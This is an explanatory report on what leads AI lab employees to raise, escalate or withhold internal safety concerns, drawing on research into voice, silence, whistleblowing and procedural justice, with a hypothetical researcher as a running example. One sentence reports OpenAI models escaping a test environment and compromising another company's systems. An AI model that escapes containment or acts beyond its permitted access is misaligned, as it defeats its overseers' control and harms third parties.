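# What makes AI lab employees raise and escalate internal safety concerns

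## What does raising a safety concern inside an AI lab involve?

AI labs are companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Before a lab releases a model, its staff test whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and whether it behaves deceptively or gets around the limits set for it. The leading labs also publish safety frameworks, which set out the tests and safeguards their models need. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. A safety concern is an employee's worry that a model, decision or practice could cause serious harm or break a safety commitment.

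Few people outside an AI lab can see what its employees see, such as tests on unreleased models, and outsiders mostly learn the results from the company. *Call on AI Companies* (AI Whistleblower Initiative, 2025) argues that employees are often the first people, and potentially the only ones, able to spot a dangerous development or a safety shortcut. The initiative is a nonprofit that supports insiders, so it has a stake in this claim, but the claim is hard to dispute. Independent evaluators have only just begun to work inside labs. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two such visits, three weeks at Anthropic and six days at OpenAI, both narrow in scope.

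Joan, a hypothetical researcher, works at a lab that will release a new model in nine days. The lab's framework requires "adequate" testing of whether the model can help with biological weapons, but doesn't specify how many days. The test plan allowed two weeks. The head of testing stopped after six days, when the model's score was below the level that requires stronger safeguards under the framework. Joan ran some of the tests. The score rose each time her team improved its prompts, and it was still rising on the sixth day. She thinks the lab stopped testing too early to know what the model can do.

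### Voice, silence, escalation and whistleblowing

If Joan tells her manager, she is using what organisational researchers call voice, which means telling someone at work about a problem or an idea they could act on, when the job does not strictly require it. *Investigating voice in action teams* quotes the usual definition, from the management scholar Morrison, as "informal and discretionary communication" that aims at improvement or change. If Joan knowingly holds back a concern she could have raised, that is silence. *Reading the Wind*, a study of how leaders' moods affect staff, separates silence from merely saying little. A colleague who never looked at the scores has nothing to report and so is not silent in this sense.

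Escalation means taking a concern to a higher or more independent body after the first recipient has not resolved it. Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act, inside or outside the organisation. *Organizational Dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985) gives the definition most researchers start from, which covers "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under an employer's control. Some earlier writers used the word only for people who report outside the organisation. The 1985 definition also includes internal reports, so a memo from Joan to the board could count as whistleblowing as well as voice.

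These terms fit safety staff poorly because finding problems is their job. Near and Miceli counted internal auditors as whistleblowers even though the role obliges them to report. Joan's job obliges her to report scores, but it is less clear whether she must also say that the whole test was inadequate, and her employer could argue either way. Ganz and Koch warn in *AI Whistleblowing Law* (2026) that this ambiguity can deprive people like her of legal protection, since an employer may claim that a researcher who raised an alarm was only doing the job.

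### The steps a concern can take

Joan would probably first mention her concern to a colleague who worked on the same tests. This takes little effort or risk, and the colleague may know a good reason for stopping on day six. She would then go to her manager, who can ask for more days or explain why there won't be any. In research reported by Board Agenda, 52% of whistleblowers first raised their concern with a line manager and 22% with higher management. Of second attempts, 14% went to a line manager and 33% to higher management.

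Beyond her own managers, Joan could go to a safety team or an internal review body, whose members examine test results and advise on release. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage in which OpenAI promises to document relevant reports to the group, along with the group's decision and reasoning. Such a body suits an argument about a rising score because its members can read the data, but it may not be able to stop a release. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on safety, urged OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the group. The index also found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

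An employee who fears for her position might use an anonymous reporting line, if her lab has one. She might also write to the board of directors or to a body with a similar oversight role, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The next step is to go outside the lab to a regulator or another public authority, and the last is to go public, usually through a journalist. A reporter who has worked with many whistleblowers wrote in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that they usually raise a concern informally more than once, and that almost all have then tried an official channel and failed before they approach the press.

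Reporters meet only the people who got as far as talking to them, but broader data show the same pattern. *Whistleblowing as a Protracted Process* (Vandekerckhove and Phillips, 2017) draws on 868 cases from a British advice line for whistleblowers. Its abstract reports that people make two or even three internal attempts before going outside the organization, if they go outside at all, and tend to look for a more independent recipient each time. People who call an advice line have probably met some difficulty already, so the study may overstate how long the process usually takes. It also provides little evidence about concerns that a manager resolved quickly. The order of the steps should still apply to AI labs, where research already depends on argument among colleagues.

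At each step up, the recipient is more independent of the people who made the decision but usually knows less about the tests. Joan's colleague understands the curve at a glance. A board member would need a briefing, and a journalist would need documents that Joan may have no right to hand over. She also has nine days, and a process with three internal attempts could easily take longer.

### Three kinds of concern

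Which step makes sense depends on the kind of concern. If the framework required fourteen days of testing and the lab released the model after six, that would be a breach of the framework. Other concerns involve a breach of law, such as a false statement to a regulator. In both cases, the person who receives the concern can check the facts against a rule. The same act can also breach both the framework and the law. California's SB 53, in force since the start of 2026, makes some safety requirements binding on the largest developers, and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a company that ignores them is breaking state law.

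Joan's concern is a disputed technical judgement. The head of testing thinks six days were "adequate", the word used in the framework, and she does not. Both may be honest and competent. Vague wording in a framework therefore leaves staff with a difference of opinion where there could have been a breach. The Future of Life Institute found that the frameworks of the leading Western labs sometimes lack numerical thresholds and clear decision authority.

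An engineer at Joan's company might have no objection to the test but disagree with the company's whole direction. He thinks that no company should be building models this powerful this fast, and that his own should stop. Real employees hold similar views. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who saw a dangerously widening gap between AI's power and human control over it. On Near and Miceli's definition, the engineer's complaint may not be whistleblowing, because they exclude attempts to change an organisation's legitimate actions, though they grant that legitimacy is "in the eye of the beholder".

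A single concern can come to fit several of these categories. Joan may come to believe that the head of testing stopped early because executives wanted the release date, and that this will happen again. She then has a technical dispute, a complaint about direction, and perhaps a suspicion of a breach. Who handles her concern will depend largely on which category she reports it under.

### Why channels built for breaches fit the other concerns poorly

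In a misconduct channel, an investigator takes the report, gathers documents, interviews the people involved and decides whether anybody broke a rule. Given Joan's report, a fair investigator would probably find that nobody did and close the file without answering her question, whether six days were enough. The investigator may not be able to judge that anyway; the AI Whistleblower Initiative notes that reports sometimes go to human resources staff who do not know how to deal with them. Using the channel also turns an argument about evidence into an accusation against the head of testing, which Joan may not want to make.

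Other institutions have separate processes for expert disagreement. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, has one for its own employees and contractors. Under the NRC's 2023 directive on differing professional opinions, staff first talk to their supervisors, and the NRC expects this to settle most issues. If it doesn't, an employee can submit the dissent formally and get an answer without having to prove misconduct. A panel of staff who know the subject reviews the dissent, and a senior manager makes a decision and must give reasons. The employee can appeal. Allegations of reprisal go through other channels, for instance the inspector general.

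The program's main weakness was that it was slow. The target for a decision was 135 business days, more than six months, and the agency did not always meet it. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports a new target of 11 to 21 business days, and 11 to 15 for objections to a position still under review. Staff use the two routes about ten times a year or less, while the agency makes thousands of decisions. The NRC's operations chief said that many of the issues were "not all that safety significant", and a new screening tool now ranks them by importance. An AI lab could copy most of this design, but even the faster version would take longer than the nine days Joan has, so the panel could finish before the release only if the lab agreed to delay it. A lab's panel would also feel commercial pressure that the NRC's does not, because the NRC has no product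 to ship.

The closest model for disagreement over direction is the US State Department's Dissent Channel, which dates from 1971. Early messages sometimes reported waste and fraud, but according to The Foreign Service Journal (2023), the channel came to carry only dissent on foreign policy and its implementation after an inspector general and whistleblower laws took over those matters. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"*, the department's rules commit it to "serious, high-level review, and response", but not to a change of policy. The engineer at Joan's lab could expect no more than that from a similar channel, but he would at least get a reply from someone with authority over what he objects to.

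The U.S. Code similarly does not protect federal employees' disclosures about lawful policy decisions, unless the employee reasonably believes that the disclosure shows some separate wrongdoing. A court ruling posted on FindLaw repeats an older judgment that the whistleblower statute "is not a weapon in arguments over policy".

### What sets AI labs apart

Research on whistleblowing developed by studying fraud, waste and other recognisable wrongs. An accountant who finds false invoices can point to something illegal that has already happened. Joan has only a forecast that the model might, with better prompting, give dangerous help to someone who might ask for it. Some concerns at labs are about harm that has already happened. For example, Charnock and colleagues recount how OpenAI models escaped a test environment and compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. But the most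 serious concerns are about events that nobody has yet seen, so an employee who waits for proof will raise them too late.

Much of the conduct that worries staff is lawful. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes a hypothetical lab that releases a model after tests show it can give extremely effective help with bioweapons. Unless some law forbade the release, California's general whistleblower statute would not protect an employee who reported it. SB 53, which passed after LawAI wrote this, narrows the gap for the most extreme risks. Lab insiders had raised the same problem in a June 2024 open letter, which said that ordinary protections "focus on illegal activity" (quoted in CryptoSlate's *OpenAI, DeepMind insiders demand AI whistleblower protections*).

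Experts also disagree about what a given test result means. Near and Miceli proposed that observers are more likely to judge an activity wrongful when the evidence is unambiguous and the activity conflicts with the organisation's own stated values. Joan has a rising curve and the word "adequate", and five specialists could give her five opinions on them. That disagreement makes it easier for a manager to dismiss the concern in good faith, and for Joan to talk herself out of it.

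AI labs have stronger reasons for confidentiality than most firms. The prompts that raised Joan's score are her best evidence, but they also show how to get dangerous help from the model. LawAI notes that public disclosure of dangerous capabilities could help bad actors or foreign powers replicate them, and that if the law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring the right employee. A lab can therefore reasonably insist that such material go only to people it has cleared or to a government office that can store it securely. This reasoning does not justify barring departing staff from criticising the company on the basis of public facts, as LawAI says OpenAI's former exit contracts would have done.

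Joan may also be wrong. The head of testing may have seen results from an outside evaluator that she has not, or may know that the model will ship with the stronger safeguards whatever its score. Near and Miceli noted that the two sides of a dispute may hold different information or apply different decision rules. *The Sound of Silence* (2016), a paper for Canada's Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner, calls the line between a sound report and an overblown one "thin and fuzzy". Joan can check part of her reasoning without breaking confidence. Ganz and Koch describe a service called Third Opinion, through which insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions that leave out confidential details. An expert there could tell her whether a score that is still climbing on day six usually means an unfinished test. She will have to ask inside the lab to learn what else the head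 of testing knew.

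## How do employees decide whether to speak up?

Before Joan asks the head of testing about day six, she has to judge whether asking will help and whether it is safe. Most research on employee voice treats the decision to speak up as a judgement about these two things. The management professors Ethan Burris and Jim Detert call this "voice calculus", in which people "weigh the expected success and benefits of speaking up against the risks" (quoted in *How to Make It Safe for People to Speak Up at Work*, Greater Good Magazine, 2023).

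A simple rule captures the idea. An employee speaks up if

pB + m > qR

Here p is the chance that the report changes something, and B is the value she places on that change. m is the value she places on acting on her conscience, which she gets whether or not anything changes. The terms that count against reporting are q, the chance of retaliation, and R, the harm retaliation would do her. All five are her own estimates, and she may be badly wrong about any of them.

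Suppose Joan thinks a report has a 10% chance of winning more days of testing, which she values at 100, and a 30% chance of provoking retaliation, which she values at -50. For now, she gives conscience no weight. These numbers, like the others in the table, are invented.

| Case | pB + m | qR | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers: p = 0.1, B = 100, m = 0, q = 0.3, R = 50 | 10 | 15 | Silence |
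| The chance of change doubles: p = 0.2 | 20 | 15 | Speech |
| The chance of retaliation halves: q = 0.15 | 10 | 7.5 | Speech |
| Conscience counts for a little: m = 6 | 16 | 15 | Speech |

So her employer could get her to report by taking concerns more seriously or by making retaliation rarer. The rule is too simple, though, because it treats the two as interchangeable.

### The reasons people give for silence

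Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees from consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals and other industries for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003). Of these, 34 had at least once felt unable to tell their bosses about an issue they thought important. Most gave more than one reason. Thirty percent of the interviewees feared a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer", 27.5% feared damaging relationships they relied on, and 25% thought speaking up would make no difference. Fewer (22.5%) feared punishment, such as losing a job or a promotion, and 20% did not want to embarrass or harm somebody else.

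R therefore has to cover much more than dismissal. Milliken and colleagues describe how being labeled a "troublemaker" could eventually damage an employee's career. Coworkers trust her less and leave her out of discussions. She then finds it harder to get their help, and her work suffers. The researchers call this part of their argument speculative, but it is easy to imagine at a lab, where Joan can't run her tests without other teams. A policy against retaliation might not prevent this, because it can happen without anyone intending to retaliate.

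The percentages are rough, because the researchers recruited everyone from part-time MBA classes at one university and asked them to recall occasions when they had kept quiet. Only 20% of them mentioned ethical or fairness issues. The most common topic, at 37.5%, was the performance or competence of a colleague or boss. That category is relevant to Joan's problem, because she cannot say that the testing was inadequate without criticising the person who stopped it.

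Milliken and colleagues thought their interviewees reasoned much as if they were weighing the expected harms and benefits of speaking up, but that such a calculation leaves out fear. Frightened people more easily remember things that confirm their fear, so they may overestimate the danger. Many of the interviewees had learned to be afraid by watching others. One woman in financial services kept quiet because a colleague who raised the same matter had been told "you got what you deserved". So q in the rule is the chance of retaliation as the employee perceives it. A lab can lower the real chance with a new policy and barely change Joan's estimate, because she is still thinking about what happened to somebody two years ago.

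### What managers can change

Psychological safety usually refers to the belief that speaking up carries little personal danger. *Weaponizing the Appraisal* quotes the Harvard professor Amy Edmondson's definition of it as a shared belief that a team is "safe for interpersonal risk-taking". It concerns humiliation and resentment as much as formal punishment, so it is relevant to most of the fears in the 2003 interviews.

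Detert and Burris (2007), in *Leadership behavior and employee voice*, studied whether managers' behaviour affects how much employees speak up. They surveyed 3,149 servers, cooks and hosts in a restaurant chain about their general manager, how safe they felt speaking up and how often they did so. They then followed 223 shift managers for ten months. In both parts of the research, staff spoke up more under managers who were open to input. Transformational leadership, a style that aims to inspire people towards change, was related to speaking up only in the first part. Openness seemed to encourage speaking up largely by making staff feel safe.

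The effects were small. According to Psych Safety's *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice*, an online summary of the paper, leaders' behaviour accounted for an additional 6% of the variation in voice in the first study and 2% in the second, after the researchers controlled in the second for how much each person had spoken up before. Detert and Burris suggested that these figures may be near the lower bound, since restaurant workers who dislike a manager can take their skills to "the store down the street". Openness might matter more to people whose skills tie them to one firm. Joan doesn't clearly belong to either group. She could probably find another job quickly, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and she may want to stay near them for the sake of safety.

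The two researchers also distinguished a manager who says their door is open from one whose behaviour explicitly welcomes input. If the head of testing asks on day five what would persuade the team to keep going, Joan can answer a question instead of having to walk in and start an argument, as she would under an open-door policy alone.

A friendly relationship is not a substitute for that kind of invitation. MacMillan (2020) found that employees on good terms with a leader were less likely to send that leader information about threats, the opposite of what the study expected. They may have more to lose by bringing bad news because they already have the leader's goodwill. Higher-ranking employees were among the few likely to give such warnings priority. Rank also matters because it gives people a sense of power. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up* describes a laboratory experiment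 and two surveys, one of healthcare workers and one across many industries, in which feeling powerless played a key role in silence. Joan's estimate of p probably depends on her standing, and a new hire with the same curve might not think anybody would listen.

### Unspoken rules about speaking up

Employees may often stay silent without the deliberate weighing that the decision rule assumes. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, studied taken-for-granted beliefs about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. They began with interviews at a large multinational high-tech company, more than 230 of them by Edmondson's account in HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety*. Employees were holding back bad news, but also ideas for improvement that their managers would probably have liked. In later studies, Detert and Edmondson developed survey measures for five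 such beliefs, which helped predict silence even after they accounted for the established explanations.

One of the five beliefs is that speaking up harms a career. Another is that managers feel ownership of current practices and will take offence if someone challenges those practices. A third is that nobody should raise a problem without proof or a clear solution. This one is especially awkward for Joan, because she can't get proof without the extra days of testing she wants to ask for.

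People who follow such beliefs may not feel afraid. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson as writing that "voice seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place". Joan might just feel that a researcher at her level doesn't second-guess the head of testing nine days before a launch. If asked for p and q, she could give numbers, but she would be working them out for the first time.

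*A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate* (Knoll, Neves and colleagues) tested whether groups share these beliefs. The researchers surveyed 696 employees in 129 teams and 67 organisations and found that colleagues tended to share them. The shared beliefs explained part of people's motives for silence that the manager's openness and the organisation's general climate did not. The researchers argue that newcomers pick up the beliefs by watching how a manager reacts to a challenge and talking about it over lunch, and that people eventually stop discussing them because everyone knows them. Their data could not show this happening over time, but the account seems plausible for AI labs, where hiring has been fast and newer staff have had to learn quickly what people do and don't question.

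### Why voice and silence are not opposites

An employee either speaks up or keeps quiet on a single issue, but over a year one person can do more of both than a colleague. She might raise thirty issues and deliberately hold back four, while he raises two and holds back none because he hasn't noticed any others. She would then score higher on both voice (speaking up) and silence (deliberately holding back). *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) combined earlier studies and found a correlation of only −0.15 between the two. If voice and silence were opposite ends of one scale, the correlation would be close to −1.

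The researchers link speaking up and staying silent to separate systems of motivation, one that moves people towards rewards and another that moves them away from threats. On this view, people speak up mainly to achieve something, even when they are giving a warning, and stay silent mainly to protect themselves. Psych Safety's *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* gives the figures from the analysis, which covered 162 papers. Perceived impact accounted for 67% of the variation in speaking up that the researchers' model could predict, and psychological safety accounted for 28%. For silence, safety accounted for 85% and impact for 11%. The model left much of the variation in both behaviours unexplained. The researchers found the same pattern when they followed employees for six months. They also found that speaking up or staying silent did not change people's later sense of impact or safety.

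*When Is Silence Golden?*, by Hao, Zhu and colleagues (2022), later reached a similar result using 168 samples with 63,134 employees. Factors such as autonomy accounted for much of the explained variation in voice, and factors such as psychological safety did the same for silence. The two analyses probably share many underlying studies, so they are not fully independent. Psych Safety regards the separation of voice from silence as the most consequential finding in a 2023 review of the field by Elizabeth Morrison, one of the 2003 interviewers.

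The decision rule does not predict this. If people simply compared pB + m with qR, a change in either p or q would affect voice and silence about equally. The rule could still hold if people who believe they have influence look for more problems and so find more to raise. They would then speak up more often without withholding any less. None of these researchers studied AI labs, and the surveys mostly concern everyday suggestions and worries, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold there. The distinction between wanting a result and avoiding harm probably does apply.

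Suppose Joan's lab bans retaliation, opens an anonymous reporting line and persuades its staff that both are real. Suppose also that it never changes a release date because of a concern. It has removed fear and left futility. With q at zero, the rule has Joan speak up however small p is, as long as it is above zero. That can't be right, and the interviews by Milliken and colleagues suggest why. The people who cited futility said things like "why bother" and "it would not be worth it". Speaking up cost them something even if nobody punished them for it. Joan would have to write up her evidence and sit through an unpleasant meeting, in a week when she has other work. Raising a problem also tends to make people anxious, whereas suggesting an improvement makes them proud, as Psych Safety reports from Morrison's review. The rule needs another term, e, for this certain cost:

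pB + m > qR + e

If p is 0.01, B is 100, m and q are zero and e is 2, then pB is 1, which is less than e, so Joan doesn't speak up. The lab would have fewer frightened employees but perhaps not many more reports, and its managers might take the lack of reports to mean that nothing was wrong.

A sense of futility can also grow with experience. *Voice in the Void* (Andrieu, Milhabet and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 654 people in total. In one, 339 university students suggested improvements to student life on four topics. After each topic, the researchers told some students that the organisers had kept their suggestions, told others that the organisers had rejected them, and told a control group nothing. The researchers had decided the answers at random. They then offered everyone an optional extra topic. Students whose suggestions had been rejected four times were less likely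 to take it up, and they felt more helpless. Nobody had threatened them, so repeated failure was enough to make some stop. The effect was modest and the stakes were trivial. A researcher worried about a biological attack would surely persist longer, but a few years of unanswered memos might still discourage her.

This helps explain why Sherf and colleagues found that speaking up does not by itself change people's expectations. People learn from the response they get. A lab that cannot act on a concern can at least explain why, though it would take separate evidence to show whether a fair hearing keeps people reporting after a refusal.

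Conversely, if a lab's leaders often adopt good ideas but react badly to criticism of a launch, staff will offer plenty of suggestions and keep the most sensitive concerns to themselves. Lively research debates on the company's message boards would then be poor evidence that people feel able to question a release. To learn about unreported concerns, managers have to ask, for example by requiring each person who ran a test to write down any reservations before the results go to the people deciding on release.

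### Doubt, and the belief that someone else has reported it

Milliken and colleagues found that 32.5% of their interviewees stayed silent partly because of something about themselves, such as inexperience or low rank. They weren't sure they were entitled to an opinion. Joan has similar doubts because the head of testing has run many more evaluations than she has.

A report does good only if Joan is right and the lab acts, so doubting herself lowers p. If she gives herself a 50% chance of being right and thinks the lab would act on a sound concern 20% of the time, then p = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, as in the starting case, and she stays silent. If a colleague then checks the curve and agrees with her, her confidence might rise to nearly 100%. That would raise p to nearly 0.2, and she would speak, even though the lab is no more likely to act on a sound concern than before. This may be why the first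 conversation with a colleague matters so much, and why an employee who can't discuss her work with anyone outside a small team is more likely to talk herself out of a concern.

A lab should not want to remove all of employees' doubts about their own concerns, because some concerns are mistaken. But low confidence is not a reliable sign that a concern is wrong. Edmondson points out in HR Magazine that people can have little confidence in a valuable idea. She cites research by Enno Siemsen and colleagues in several US manufacturing and service companies, which found that psychological safety helps people speak up despite low confidence. This gives a lab more time to respond, since a tentative concern is easy to check when it is raised early.

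She may also assume that somebody else has raised the matter, since several people ran the tests and all saw the same scores. Hussain, Shu and colleagues (2019) studied this situation in *The voice bystander effect*, named after the finding that people are less likely to help a stranger when others are present. Maryland Smith's *The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (2019) describes their three studies. In a survey of 132 employees and their managers at a large electronics company, employees were less willing to speak up about problems they believed others also knew about. The results were the same in experiments with 163 undergraduates and 440 working adults.

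Simple arithmetic can explain part of this effect. Suppose five people on Joan's team would each put p at 0.2 if they were the only one who knew. The comparison would be 20 against 15, so each would speak up. Now suppose each believes there is an 80% chance that one of the others will report the problem anyway. Each person's report would then make a difference only in the remaining 20% of cases, so p falls to 0.04, the comparison becomes 4 against 15, and all five keep quiet.

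But the effect Hussain and colleagues found persisted when they allowed for whether people thought speaking up was safe and whether they thought it would make a difference. They concluded that each person feels less responsible when others know, which means a smaller m in the rule. They studied ordinary workplace problems, and the effect could well be stronger at a lab where hundreds of people can read the same test results. Of the 34 people who told Milliken and colleagues about staying silent, 26 thought their coworkers knew about the issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud, is an extreme case. Sherron Watkins, a vice-president who did speak up, testified to "widespread knowledge of the company's shaky finances". A lab can counter the effect by making a named person responsible for raising doubts about each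 test.

### People who report at great cost

The rule describes most people's behaviour fairly well. In the research behind MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Courage to Be Candid*, the more courage people thought an act required, the less often it happened. But *Speaking up under constraints*, a 2026 study of young construction workers, identified a group who spoke up about safety even though their jobs were insecure and they expected to suffer for it. These workers had political skill, had control over their work and felt psychologically safe. They can still fit the rule, because someone who knows how to raise a problem is more likely to succeed and less likely to give offence.

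The rule explains less well why someone who expects to lose a career reports anyway. If q is 0.9 and R is 500, the right-hand side is 450. With p at 0.1 and B at 100, the hoped-for change contributes 10, so the rule can explain the report only if m, the weight of conscience, is above 440. Researchers could always choose an m that large afterwards, but then the rule would fit any behaviour and explain nothing. To test the rule, they would have to measure m before people decided.

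A large B could also make speaking up worthwhile, and this matters more at AI labs than elsewhere. If Joan valued the change at 10,000 because it might prevent a mass killing, even p = 0.01 would give her 100, against the original 15. With those numbers, almost everybody at a lab should speak up about the most serious risks. But the changes that would prevent the worst harm, such as delaying a major release, are also those a company is least willing to make, so p may fall as B rises. And Joan's report would at best lead to more testing of one model, which would reduce an uncertain risk by an uncertain amount.

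Some people may not weigh their conscience against the risks of speaking up. A researcher who thinks "I can't put my name to this" has ruled out silence, much as other people rule out speaking without ever weighing it. Yet a strong sense of duty does not always rule out silence. A man in financial services told Milliken and colleagues that he felt "a moral imperative to act" when his firm was pushing out a co-worker, but that he did nothing because he feared for his job.

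Staying silent can also harm employees, which the rule leaves out. *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice* combined 84 studies with 34,975 participants and found that people who withheld more and spoke up less tended to be more burnt out, with an overall correlation of 0.36. Exhausted people may lack the energy to speak, so the correlation does not prove that silence caused the burnout. If silence does cause some of it, an employee who keeps quiet about something serious suffers for it month after month, and reporting the concern looks less irrational, even at great personal risk.

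The rule also treats speaking up as a single decision, but the people who lose the most by it have usually made several. Joan would risk almost nothing with her first question to the head of testing. If the answer is dismissive and colleagues begin to call her difficult, she has already lost some of what R measures, so she has less left to lose by writing to the board. She may also be angrier, which raises m. Each step can satisfy the rule when she takes it, even if she ends up losing far more in total than she would have accepted on the first day.

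## Does fair treatment make people more willing to report?

Suppose Joan shows the head of testing the rising score. He hears her out, asks two colleagues to check the curve, and comes back the next day to explain why he thinks six days were enough. Research on procedural justice, the perceived fairness of the process behind a decision, suggests that she would feel differently about reporting again than if he had dismissed her without listening, even though he would have rejected her concern either way.

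### The origins of procedural justice theory

The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker founded the field with experiments on mock legal disputes, collected in *Procedural Justice* (1975). Participants tended to find the process fairer when each side presented its own evidence than when a neutral investigator gathered it, even if they lost. Thibaut and Walker concluded that people will let somebody else make the decision as long as they can present their own case. They reasoned that people who control the evidence expect a better chance of a just result.

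In 1980 another psychologist, Gerald Leventhal, extended the idea to many other kinds of decisions, such as those about pay. He listed six criteria that people use to judge a procedure.

| Criterion | What it requires | Example from a safety report |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The same rules for everyone, every time | Joan's concern gets the same review as a senior researcher's |
| Freedom from bias | A decision-maker with no stake in the answer | The person who stopped the test does not judge whether he stopped it too early |
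| Accuracy | Good information | The reviewer looks at the scores from all six days |
| Correctability | A way to reverse mistakes | Joan can appeal, and a worse score on day eight reopens the question |
| Representation | A voice for everyone the decision affects | Someone on the review panel speaks for the public |
| Ethicality | Respect for basic moral standards | Nobody searches Joan's private messages to find out who agrees with her |

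The head of testing fails the second criterion however politely he behaves, because he is reviewing his own decision.

Allan Lind and Tom Tyler gave another reason why people care about procedure in *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988). They argued that people read their treatment by those in authority as a sign of their standing in the group, so a fair hearing matters to them even if it doesn't improve their chances of getting what they want. Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this in 1990 with students who were given a work target by an experimenter. Students who could comment only after the target was fixed thought the procedure fairer than students who couldn't comment at all, and those who could comment beforehand thought it fairer still. Both reasons therefore seem partly right. The experiment also shows that people can value a hearing that has no chance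 of changing anything, which is worrying when the hearing is about a safety hazard.

### Three kinds of fairness

Researchers now usually divide fairness at work into procedural, interactional and distributive justice. Interactional justice concerns personal treatment, including respect and an honest explanation, and distributive justice concerns the outcome (Soni, 2014, *Perceptions of Justice as a Catalyst for Whistleblowing amongst Trainee Auditors*).

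Joan could get any of these without the others. The head of testing might be rude to her but send the data to an independent reviewer, or he might be charming and not send it to anyone. He might also grant the extra days because he owed her manager a favour, which would give her the outcome she wanted through a bad process.

Distributive justice is hard to apply to safety concerns. Much of the research on it deals with pay and promotion, which the employee receives, but Joan is asking for more testing, which would mostly benefit strangers. In whistleblowing experiments, an outcome usually counts as fair if the company stopped the wrongdoing. That is very close to p in the decision rule, the chance that a report changes something, so a finding about "distributive justice" may really be about whether people think reporting is futile.

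### Why fairness might encourage reporting

A fair process may encourage reports because it signals that the company will handle them well, which raises p. It may also lower q, the perceived chance of retaliation, because a manager who follows the rules and stays civil seems less likely to take revenge. Or, as Lind and Tyler's work suggests, fair treatment may make employees identify with the organisation and report its problems because those problems feel like their own. In the rule, that would raise B and m, the values Joan places on the change and on acting well.

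These explanations all predict more reports under a fair process, so a study that finds only that reports increased cannot distinguish between them. They differ in what they predict will happen when a fair hearing ends in a refusal.

If Joan mainly cares whether reports work, a refusal gives her reason to expect less from reporting again. Suppose she thinks her lab is equally likely to be one that acts on 40% of sound concerns or one that acts on 5%. Her p is then 0.225, the average of the two. If the lab refuses one sound concern, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence) lowers p to about 0.19. After five refusals, it is about 0.08. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why she might keep reporting after one courteous refusal and give up after several. If a refusal persuades her that she was wrong, she learns nothing from it about how the lab treats sound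 concerns.

If fear was holding an employee back, having a concern rejected without being punished for raising it should make the next one easier to raise, though she may decide that it isn't worth the trouble.

If fair treatment works by making her feel that she belongs, one refusal should only slightly reduce her willingness to raise new concerns. But it should make her less willing to pursue the refused one, because loyal members tend to accept decisions their group reached fairly. She would probably not write to the board, and would be even less likely to call a regulator.

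Research on loyalty only partly supports that last prediction. *Organizational Commitment and Whistle-Blowing* (1994), a study of a national sample of management accountants, found that intention to report was higher among people with moderate commitment to their employer than among the least or most committed. But *An examination of the layers of workplace influences in ethical judgments*, which studied senior staff on audit teams, linked commitment to the firm with perseverance in reporting. Identification with the profession, rather than the firm, made a first report more likely. If that holds at AI labs, a loyal Joan would keep arguing inside the company after a refusal. Her first report would depend more on her sense of what a good researcher does, which the lab influences less.

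### Experiments with accountants and auditors

Most direct tests of fairness use invented stories about fraud. For Seifert's dissertation, *The influence of organizational justice on the perceived likelihood of whistle-blowing* (2006), 273 internal auditors and 244 management accountants judged how likely an employee was to report fraud internally. Fair procedures, fair dealings with management and fair outcomes each raised their estimates, which were highest when all three were fair and lowest when none was. In *The influence of organizational justice on accountant whistleblowing* (2010), Seifert, Sweeney and colleagues reported the same three effects from an experiment with 447 people in the same two occupations. According to Soni, their story was about an accountant who might report a chief financial officer.

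Soni adapted these materials for 157 trainee auditors in South Africa. In the story, a trainee called Jack notices that a pharmaceutical client has misstated its research spending, and a partner in the audit firm advises him to "let sleeping dogs lie". Participants read six short additions to the story, each about how the firm had dealt with an earlier report, and rated how likely Jack was to report the partner, from 1 (definitely not) to 9 (definitely).

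| Kind of justice | Unfair version | Fair version | Mean rating, unfair | Mean rating, fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | A supposedly anonymous hotline had kept a caller's number | The hotline kept the caller anonymous | 3.61 | 6.94 |
| Interactional | The supervisor gave a low rating to a trainee who had reported a senior | The supervisor recommended such a trainee for an award | 3.85 | 7.22 |
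| Distributive | The firm ignored a report of false mileage claims | The firm investigated and stopped the claims | 4.55 | 6.83 |

The fair versions had large effects, raising willingness to report by about 3.3 points for procedural justice, 3.4 for interactional justice and 2.3 for distributive justice. Soni names interactional justice as the greatest motivation, but its lead over procedural justice in the fair versions was only 0.28 points, and Soni's analysis treats the two as equally effective. The unfair outcome discouraged reporting least, perhaps because false mileage claims are minor compared with misstated accounts, so a firm that ignored the first might still act on the second.

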